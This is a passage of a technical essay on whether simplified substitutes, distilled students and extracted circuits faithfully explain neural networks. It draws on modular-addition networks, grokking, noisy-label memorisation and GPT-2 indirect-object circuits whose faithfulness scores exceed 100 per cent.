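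$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon),$$

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. If the remainder $\varepsilon$ is small, a large misfit guarantees a large improvement. If it isn't, the inequality guarantees little, and disagreement may consist largely of new errors, as it did with the film reviews.

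None of these scores shows whether a student uses its teacher's method. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the networks' internal features and found that distilled image classifiers resembled their teachers more than networks trained on labels did, but distilled language models often resembled their teachers less. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out that a student trained only on outputs has to find its own way to do the task. The paper's method also trains the student to match selected internal circuits of the teacher. Students trained this way used mechanisms more like their teachers' and outperformed students trained on outputs alone.

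### How a student can improve on its teacher

A student can learn more from a teacher's outputs than the teacher learned from the correct answers. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, give one explanation using kernel regression, a simpler kind of model than a neural network. Kernel regression fits a curve to noisy data by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, often for roughness. The size of the penalty depends on a number $c$. Such a penalty is a form of *regularisation*, a way to limit overfitting.

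One can write the training labels as a sum of fixed patterns, or components. Each has a strength $d$, which depends on the inputs and the type of penalty but not on the labels. Fitting the curve multiplies each component of the labels by

$$\frac{d}{d+c}.$$

The student then treats the teacher's predictions as its labels, so its own fit multiplies each component by such a factor again. Suppose for simplicity that $c$ is 1 both times. A strong component with $d = 10$ keeps 10/11, or 0.91, of its size in the teacher and 0.83 in the student. A weak one with $d = 0.1$ keeps 0.09 in the teacher and 0.008 in the student. The strong component has lost little, while the weak one has almost disappeared. (In the full analysis, $c$ changes each round, because Mobahi and colleagues fix how closely each curve must fit its labels and let $c$ follow from that.)

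Whether this helps depends on what the weak component contains. Suppose the true curve has a strong component of size 1 and no weak component, but noise adds a weak component of size 3 to the labels. The teacher's predictions have components of 0.91 and 0.27, with a total squared error of 0.083. The student's have components of 0.83 and 0.025, with an error of 0.031. If the noise has size 1 instead, the teacher's error is 0.017 and the student's is 0.030. The student is now worse because its extra shrinkage adds more error in the strong component than it removes from the weak one.

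More rounds eventually do harm for the same reason. When Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly distilled image classifiers, test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts, although the theory applies only approximately to real neural networks. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved for a related kind of regression that a student can make up for a teacher with too little regularisation. If the teacher has too much, a student that sees only its predictions cannot improve on it, as *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) notes in discussing their work. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if the student also sees the original labels, the best mixture of labels and predictions beats the teacher at almost every penalty setting. When the teacher has too much regularisation,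 its predictions can get a *negative* weight in that mixture, which means the student improves by moving away from them.

In the simple regression case, the student is a filtered version of its teacher, and anyone who knows the factors can calculate one from the other. Researchers have also improved language models by removing weak components directly. But this kind of filtering removes weak components that are correct as readily as those that are noise. It also can't fully explain distillation in neural networks, where students settle on different solutions depending on where they start.

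### Small models that guess but still predict

A substitute with a bad score can still be useful. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small models can predict how a change of training data will affect a large one. They trained language models of several sizes on each of ten collections of text, then checked whether the collections that gave small models a low loss also did so for a model with 760 million parameters. The small models, or *proxies*, learned from the same text as the large model and never from its outputs, so they were not its students.

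Proxies with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computing to train, generally tracked the large model closely. On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, even proxies that did no better than random guessing did so. Such a model can still be informative because its loss responds to small changes in the probability of the correct answer, even if it rarely ranks that answer first. But the smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, tracked the large model poorly on two question-answering tests, and predictions for individual questions were less reliable on some tests than on others.

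Khaddaj and colleagues wanted to predict how the large model's loss depends on its training data, and these proxies do that well. They would be poor at predicting the large model's answers, and the experiment doesn't show that they share its internal method.

Accuracy above the teacher's is poor evidence that a distilled student is a good copy, and accuracy near the teacher's is not much better. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation has succeeded. Even high agreement with the teacher should be compared, as Stanton and colleagues did, with the agreement of a student distilled from an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher almost as often, most of the agreement reflects the task.

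## A formula that improves a network trained on modular addition

A distilled student is about as hard to interpret as its teacher, so it is difficult to find out why they disagree. The modular-addition formula is easier to examine because Nanda and colleagues derived it from the network's weights and tested their account of the network piece by piece. It is the clearest case of *denoising*, which means removing parts of the original that researchers judge to be noise rather than part of its method.

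### How the network adds

The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It is a one-layer transformer. An embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values, four attention heads carry information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign, and 512 neurons process the result. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, a function called ReLU. A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

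The network's method is called the Fourier multiplication algorithm. First, the embedding places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. A number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. This network relies on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

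Next, the attention heads and neurons add the two angles. If $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, so that $u+v = w_k(a+b)$, the identities they use are

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v.$$

The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer $c$ by a similar identity, which gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines:

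$$\text{logit}(a,b,c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because a multiple of 113 is a whole number of turns. Other answers can come close at one frequency but not at all five. Take 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17, and suppose for simplicity that the five weights are equal:

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
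|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, the three candidates would almost tie. Frequency 35 rules out 9, and frequencies 41 and 52 contribute most to ruling out 1.

The weights support this account. The output weights consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, with less than 0.55% of their size left over. Along the ten matching directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' outputs.

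### What each replacement did

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network, one at a time, and measured the loss on the test pairs.

| Change to the network | Test loss (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Remove the direct path that bypasses the neurons | 9.12 |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted polynomials in sines and cosines | 2.48 |
| Replace the S-shaped function in the attention heads with a straight line | 2.12 |
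| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs | 1.19 |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | 0.724 |
| Restrict the neurons to the predicted terms in $a+b$ | 0.554 |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 0.47 |

The polynomials, which are meant to copy each neuron as it is, make the network about 3% worse. The last four changes remove whatever the account leaves out, and all of them lower the loss. Removing the non-key frequencies also reduced the loss in four more networks trained from different random starts, by a factor of between 3.4 and 3.9. Removing the key frequencies from those networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

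The row for removing the direct path around the neurons doesn't fit the pattern, because the loss almost quadruples. Nanda and colleagues still leave this path out of their account, arguing that the loss was tiny to begin with. That is reasonable, but the fivefold improvement starts from the same tiny loss. If the increase is too small to matter, it is hard to give the improvement much weight as evidence for the formula.

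### Where the gain comes from

The network and the formula both answer every test pair correctly, so the formula improves only the confidence of the answers. When the loss is this low, it is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin between the correct logit and its competitors. The network's loss corresponds to a margin of about 15.2 and the formula's to about 16.9. The fivefold drop in loss therefore reflects an increase in margin of about 1.6 logit units, or 11%.

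Nanda and colleagues note that once a model is perfectly accurate, the easiest way to lower its loss further is to scale up all the logits. The formula's improvement did not come from such scaling, because they fitted its five weights to the network's own logits by least squares, which cannot add variance. The fitted logits have 95% of the original variance.

The formula evens out the margins. Its logit for a candidate depends only on how far the candidate is from the right answer, so its margin is the same for every problem. The network's margin varies from problem to problem, and the problems with small margins dominate its average loss. Suppose a network has a margin of 14 on one problem and 18 on another. Its average loss is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. With a margin of 16 on both, the loss would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times lower, although the average margin is the same.

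This holds in general. For each problem, line up the candidates by their distance $x$ from the right answer, and average the logits at each distance over all problems:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{113^2}\sum_{a,b}\text{logit}(a,\,b,\,a+b-x).$$

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of $\bar{s}$ cannot exceed the network's average loss over the same problems. Fitting the formula amounts to computing the average $\bar{s}$ and then dropping all but the five key frequencies, and only the second step can raise the loss.

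The lower loss is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging would remove any variation between problems, whether it came from noise or from the network's method. It also uses the correct answers, because lining up the candidates requires knowing $a+b$. The frequencies and their weights come from the network, but the form of the formula already contains the solution to the task.

### Leftover memorisation

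The better evidence that the missing 5% is noise comes from training. The network soon got its training pairs right, but it failed on the other pairs until roughly the 10,000th epoch (pass through the training data), when it quickly became accurate on them too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures. For the *restricted loss*, they reduced the logits to a constant plus the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. For the *excluded loss*, they removed only those waves from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. A network that has memorised its training pairs should have a low excluded loss, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and removing a few does little harm.

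The two measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss fall, while the test loss and the restricted loss stay high. The network doesn't yet use the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. The training and test losses barely change, although the network is switching from one method to the other.
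- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply.

The training procedure included *weight decay*, which continually pulls all weights towards zero. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarises a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues. In their account, the general method produces larger logits than memorisation for the same total size of weights, so under weight decay it eventually replaces memorisation.

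Before the cleanup, the network was already more accurate when restricted to the key frequencies than it was as a whole. The material outside those frequencies lowered its accuracy at that stage, and training itself later removed much of it. The formula therefore describes the state the network was moving toward, which is good evidence for denoising and doesn't depend on the final loss.

It is a further claim that the last 5% of the variance also comes from leftover memorisation. If it does, the formula should fit better when a network has had little need to memorise. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on larger shares of the pairs, and those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately. As expected, the formula explained 96.4%, 99.0% and 98.6% of the variance in the networks trained on 60%, 70% and 90% of the pairs. But it explained only 63.9% in the network trained on 80%, although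 that network was more than 99.95% accurate. Leftover memorisation is not a plausible explanation for the remaining 36.1%, because a network trained on that many pairs has little need to memorise.

Memorisation may not be a separate component either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network without attention and found that many frequencies grow inside each neuron at once. The network first memorises with this mixture, which the paper calls a perturbed Fourier solution. Weight decay then prunes all but the leading frequency in each neuron. This supports deleting stray frequencies, although in this network they share neurons with the frequencies the method uses.

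Whether part of a network looks like noise also depends on which waves a researcher uses to analyze it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the algorithm for modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered" and studies a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. In ordinary Fourier analysis, such networks seem to use all frequencies, which suggested a less readable method. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, the modular counterpart of ordinary logarithms. Keeping only a handful of the ordinary frequencies would have deleted much of this method.

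### Clocks and pizzas

Even a perfect formula for the logits would not show how the network computes them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and reported two different methods. One, which they call the *clock*, is the method Nanda and colleagues described. In the other, the *pizza*, the network also places both numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them, which needs no multiplication.

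A 12-hour clock face shows why midpoints are enough. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line joining 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from which line is nearest to the midpoint, or equivalently, which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

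This weakness appears in the logits. At each frequency, the pizza method gives

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is the clock's cosine multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle, the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined was 32.8% accurate, and with three it reached 91.4%. The full network was always right.

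Which method a network learned depended largely on the strength of its attention. Zhong and colleagues varied this from zero, where the network gives both numbers equal weight, to normal. Networks tended to learn the pizza method when attention was weak and the clock method when it was strong, and both kinds reached perfect accuracy. Some networks may have combined the two methods, and others did not arrange the numbers in circles at all.

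The two methods could be distinguished by fidelity but not by task performance. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula about 99%. Loss would have been misleading, because the clock formula, when fitted to an ideal pizza network, replaces the varying factor with its average, about 0.64. By the averaging argument, this can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged, so the clock formula would match or outperform the network while misdescribing how it works.

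### Later accounts of the same networks

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Yip and colleagues answered that question for pizza networks. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, a shift in the wave it responds to, and the neurons' phases are spread around the circle. Adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

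$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. The method always has a small error because the network has finitely many neurons. The network also has weaker waves at twice each key frequency. They would be easy to mistake for noise, but they help when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

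McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the differences between these methods have been overstated. They propose that all the networks follow one template, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use approximate groups instead. Each first-layer neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to the favoured set at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they replaced neurons with simple waves in networks of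 one to four layers, accuracy did not fall in most training set-ups.

In this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same plan. The template covers many more networks than either account, but in less detail, because it doesn't specify how the neurons come to favour the right sets.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs at a given frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts, rather than the ring that the clock method predicts. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks also showed almost no difference between the two types.

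All these networks add modulo 59, so the result is only indirect evidence about the network that adds modulo 113. If it carries over, the formula for the logits still holds, but the second step of the account needs revision. The attention heads would mostly add the two positions on the circle, and the neurons would do the computation that the account partly assigns to attention. The good fit of second-order polynomials to the neurons wouldn't be evidence against this, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, and ReLU produces second-order terms even from a simple wave.

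He and colleagues describe the neurons in a network that adds modulo 23 as taking a majority vote. Each neuron's contribution to the logits contains the useful term $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and two unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase. Because the phases are evenly spread, the unwanted terms cancel when the network sums the neurons' contributions.

He and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the loss fell from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to a value that rounds to zero. ReLU equals half the input plus half its absolute value, and the half-input terms cancel across neurons, so the swap roughly doubles every logit. The altered network has a lower loss, but the absolute value does not describe what the original neurons compute.

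He and colleagues prove that if the neurons are perfectly spread out and square their inputs, the voting produces logits with a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at twice each input. For 5 + 9, the main peak is at 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. The voting itself causes the false peaks, so they would appear even if the network had never memorised anything. Fitting the formula averages the logits by distance from the right answer, which would spread the false peaks evenly over all candidates and double the margin. The substitute would then score better because it leaves out a real feature of how the network adds.

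## A working algorithm extracted from networks that fail

The modular-addition formula improved a network that already got every answer right. Swaroop applied a similar method to networks that got almost every answer wrong, and it produced substitutes that were almost always right.

Swaroop trained networks with a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97. Each network trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. In some runs, Swaroop also replaced up to 30% of the training labels with random wrong answers.

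### How the extraction works

Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: one for the first input number, one for the second, and one for the 97 possible answers. In networks trained on correct labels, most of these lists form waves, as in the Fourier method of the previous section. The input weights are closer to square waves than to smooth cosines. A square wave switches between one positive and one negative value.

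Swaroop rebuilds the network one neuron at a time:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the weights for the first number.
2. Read off the phase of the strongest wave in each of the three lists. Call these phases $\phi_a$, $\phi_b$ and $\phi_{\text{out}}$.
3. Replace the two input lists with perfect square waves and the output list with a perfect cosine, using that frequency and those phases. Give every wave a height of 1, and set the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) to zero.

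This reduces about 74,500 weights to 1,024 numbers, four per neuron. The substitute works if the phases satisfy $\phi_{\text{out}} = \phi_a + \phi_b$. A rebuilt neuron turns on only when both of its input waves are positive, which happens for about a quarter of pairs. If the relation holds and the neuron has frequency $k$, then averaged over all possible input phases, it adds

$$\frac{2}{\pi^2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{97}\right)$$

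to the logit for answer $c$. This is the same cosine as in the modular-addition formula. A single neuron is unreliable, since its contribution to the right answer averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.68. But the averages add up in proportion to the number of neurons, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root. For 256 neurons, the total averages 52 with a standard deviation of 11. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the average would be zero for every answer.

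The table gives accuracy on pairs outside the training set, averaged over 15 networks at each noise level. The fourth column gives the agreement bound calculated from these accuracies. For the last column, Swaroop rebuilt copies of the networks saved when they first matched 99% of their training labels, including the corrupted ones. At that stage, the networks themselves got at most 0.1% of the unseen pairs right.

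| Corrupted labels | Trained network | Substitute | Greatest possible agreement | Substitute built at memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.94% | 85.2% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 55.7% | 84.0% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% | 21.5% | 82.9% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 97.4% | 3.8% | 72.9% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 4.6% | 67.6% |

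### The network's wrong answers

At 30% noise, the substitute fails as an account of the network's answers, because someone who used it to predict them would be wrong at least 95% of the time.

It also misses a pattern in the errors. Random guessing would get one pair in 97 right, or about 68 of the 6,586 unseen pairs. The networks that had just memorised correct labels got essentially none, so their outputs must have been biased against the right answers. This is probably because each answer occurs only once for any given first or second number. For example, 60 + 70 leaves 33, and no other pair with 60 first or 70 second does. A network that has mainly learned which answers go with each number has therefore never seen 33 with either number in that position, and will favour answers it has seen. Corrupted labels occasionally break this pattern, which may be why accuracy at memorisation rises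 slightly with noise, from 0% to 0.1%.

### What comes from the network

The substitute contains something the network learned. When Swaroop put random weights through the same procedure, the result was right about one time in 97, so the procedure doesn't create the phase relation by itself. Swaroop also measured the relation directly in "structured neurons", whose input weights are clearly periodic. The correlation between $\phi_{\text{out}}$ and $\phi_a + \phi_b$ was at least 0.996 at every noise level, although there were fewer structured neurons at higher noise. Swaroop selected these neurons for periodicity, not for the phase relation, so the selection can't explain the correlation.

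Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explain why this structure survives corrupted labels. Random labels favour no particular frequency, so in their analysis of early training, corrupting 30% of the labels leaves the push towards waves at about 70% of its strength, plus some random error. In networks trained with 10% of labels corrupted, they found that the growth of the most wave-like neurons came mainly from the correct labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the labels and failed on unseen pairs. With a little weight decay, it memorised the corrupted labels but still learned to add. With more, it learned to add without memorising the corrupted labels.

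The 95.8% is much weaker evidence than the phase relation. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, with no training at all, by choosing random input phases and setting each output phase to their sum. With 256 neurons, these networks got 98.5% right, which is better than the substitutes extracted at 30% noise. Accuracy depended heavily on size, with only 7% for 16 neurons and 80% for 128. So a high score is what one would expect from any 256 neurons that obey the relation and cover the frequencies evenly, and it tells us almost nothing more about the network they came from. (The substitutes for networks trained on correct labels did slightly better, at 99.9%, perhaps because training spreads the phases more evenly than chance does.)

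In fact, the score tends to rise as less of the network remains. Take the networks that had just memorised correct labels:

| What remains of the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0% |
| Frequencies, phases, wave heights and biases | 55% |
| Frequencies and phases | 85% |
| Nothing (built from scratch with the phase relation) | 98.5% |

The wave heights matter because the waves are still very weak at this stage. Swaroop scores periodicity by dividing the size of the strongest frequency by the average size of all frequencies. Random weights score 2 to 3, and a neuron counts as structured if it scores above 7.5. At memorisation, the average score was 2.6 and no neuron counted as structured. Only 16% of neurons had the same strongest frequency in all three lists. The extraction gives every wave a height of 1, so a component that was faint in the original neuron becomes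 the whole neuron.

Swaroop concludes that a memorising network already contains much of the algorithm and that grokking sharpens it. This is a fair description of the frequencies and phases. But the wave heights, which the substitute leaves out, help determine how much the algorithm affects the answers, so the network is not just running the algorithm with a little noise.

### A working network with a failed substitute

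The method can also fail on a network that works. When Swaroop replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the trained networks got 99.6% of unseen pairs right and their substitutes got 0.8%. Nearly all the neurons in these networks were structured.

Swaroop notes that tanh neurons follow a slightly different phase relation, in which $\phi_{\text{out}}$ equals either $\phi_a + \phi_b$ or that sum plus half a turn. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the extraction copies each neuron's actual output phase, including any half-turn.

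When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, they also tried other functions, and those results suggest what else went wrong. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $x^2$ and $x^4$, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance for addition modulo 23, with $x$ and $x^3$. Like tanh, $x$ and $x^3$ are odd functions, meaning that reversing the sign of the input only reverses the sign of the output. In Swaroop's substitute, the two square waves add up to −2, 0 or 2, which tanh turns into −0.96, 0 or 0.96. If the substitute keeps its tanh neurons, each one therefore just adds its two inputs and rescales the total. The logits are then the sum of one term that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, with no term that depends on both.

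The trained networks presumably avoid this problem with their biases or with uneven waves, both of which the extraction removes. A bias moves a neuron onto a curved part of tanh, and the sign of the bias determines which way that part curves. This might also explain the half-turns. Rebuilding the tanh networks with their biases could test the idea.

### Memorising and generalising neurons

Deleting parts of the trained network gives more direct evidence than rebuilding it from ideal waves. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) did this with networks that also added modulo 97. The main networks had 500 neurons that squared their inputs. These networks were trained on half of all pairs, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without regularisation, they reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the corrupted ones, and got nearly all the unseen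 pairs right.

The networks used largely separate neurons for memorisation and for the general rule. Some neurons had strongly periodic weights and others did not. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the least periodic neurons first, the networks gradually stopped reproducing corrupted labels but still did well on unseen pairs. When they deleted the most periodic first, accuracy on unseen pairs fell while the networks kept reproducing corrupted labels. With enough weight decay during training, almost no memorising neurons remained, and the networks gave the true sum even for training pairs with corrupted labels.

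These deletions show what each group of neurons does in the original network, which Swaroop's extraction does not. But the networks in those experiments could already add. Doshi and colleagues also found that, with too much corruption or too little data, networks memorised all their training labels and only guessed on unseen pairs. Swaroop's failing networks are more like these, which the deletion experiments didn't cover.

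As Doshi and colleagues deleted the memorising neurons from networks trained without weight decay, the loss on unseen pairs went up and down instead of steadily falling. They suggest that these neurons store corrupted labels but also cancel unwanted terms that the periodic neurons leave in the logits. Accuracy does not measure this cancellation because it depends only on which logit is largest.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a less clear separation between the rule and the memorised labels in ReLU networks trained to add modulo 113. They kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Even with 80% of the training labels corrupted, the filtered networks could get nearly all unseen pairs right. The removed frequencies could still reproduce most of the corrupted labels but were little use on unseen pairs. Selecting whole neurons worked much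 less well than selecting frequencies, so the rule and the memorised labels must share many neurons.

This supports Swaroop's claim more strongly than Swaroop's own extraction does, because the filter keeps the waves at the heights the network learned. The filter had a smaller effect in a transformer. After Liu and Lu removed all but 20 frequencies from its output weights, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of corrupted labels it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

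### Hidden knowledge in image classifiers

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) report a similar result in networks that classify images. They trained the networks on partly corrupted labels, then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations of each layer. For most networks, a probe on at least one layer did better on test images than the network itself. They call the probe's accuracy *latent generalisation* and the network's own accuracy *model generalisation*.

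Here the random-weight control gave a different result, with probes also scoring well above chance on untrained networks. Some of their accuracy therefore comes from the images and the probe, not from what the network learned. An earlier study, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), used corrupted labels to fit probes to networks trained on correct labels. The probes often came close to or exceeded the networks' own test accuracy, so the probe itself can evidently average out a good deal of label noise.

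Ketha and Ramaswamy also used a probe to rewrite the weights of a network's last layer, which in many cases immediately improved the network's accuracy. This shows that the last layer could have used the information, but not that the original network was using it.

### What a full account would have to add

Swaroop's substitute explains a *latent structure*, a pattern in the weights that can do the task once someone isolates and amplifies it. An explanation of the network's *behaviour* would have to account for the answers it actually gives. The structure is worth knowing about even when it has little effect on those answers, because in a network trained on correct labels, for example, it is an early sign of the method the network will eventually use. At 30% noise, however, the same kind of structure is present when the network memorises its training data, yet the network never learns to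 add, so the substitute alone is not enough even to predict how training will turn out.

A full account of the failing network would have to include the memorised part, show how it produces the corrupted labels, and compare its strength with that of the rule. Doshi and colleagues give an idea of what this might look like. For training pairs with corrupted labels, their networks' logits had two peaks, one at the corrupted label and one at the true sum, and the higher peak determined the answer. Unseen pairs have no stored label, so the account would need to explain why the failing network gives a particular wrong answer, and why it is right less often than chance.

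Explaining the two parts separately would still not be enough because, as Liu and Lu point out, their outputs don't add up to the network's output. Suppose the rule contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and the memorised part contributes −2. The neuron outputs 1, but the two parts on their own would give 3 and 0.

A useful experiment would be to remove the strongest frequency from every neuron of a failing network and record which answers change. If hardly any change, the rule has almost no influence on the network's answers, however well it works by itself.

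## Circuits that score above 100 per cent

Researchers can hope to describe all of a network that only adds. A language model does many things, so they usually pick one behaviour and look for the circuit behind it. Some circuits do the task better than the full model, although one might expect them to do it slightly worse because they are only part of the model.

### How researchers score a circuit

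To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A common measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong answer, averaged over many prompts.

Even with every part ablated, a model may lean slightly towards one answer, and a circuit should get no credit for that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore define the faithfulness ratio as

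$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the measure, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every part ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 4.1 for the circuit. The ratio is then (4.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 1.2, or 120%. Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide 4.1 by 3.5, which gives 117%.

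A circuit can reach a ratio of 1.2 by being more confident than the model, without being right more often. A logit difference of 3.5 in the model makes the right answer about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 4.1 in the circuit makes it about 60 times as probable.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio and explains how it can exceed 1. Some parts of a model raise the score on a task and others lower it. A circuit that doesn't reproduce the balance between them can score higher than the full model.

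### Heads that push against the right answer

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model was given sentences that name two people together, such as Mary and John, and then break off after a phrase like "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words could also come next.

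Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information those sentences share, such as that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name.

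"Interpretability in the Wild" found the name movers by replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three random names. The logit difference fell sharply when the replaced head was a name mover, but rose sharply for two other heads. These *negative name mover heads*, numbered 10.7 and 11.10 for their layer and position, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

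In the earlier example, the name movers might add 3.6 to the baseline of 0.5 and the negative heads subtract 0.6. The full model then scores 3.5. A circuit without the negative heads scores 4.1, which gives the ratio of 1.2.

Wang and colleagues kept the negative heads in their published circuit, whose logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative heads or the *backup heads*, which normally do something else but copy the name when the name movers are ablated. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's. By this score alone, the simpler circuit is the better account of the model, even though it leaves out two heads known to have a large effect on the model's answers.

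### What the negative heads do in ordinary text

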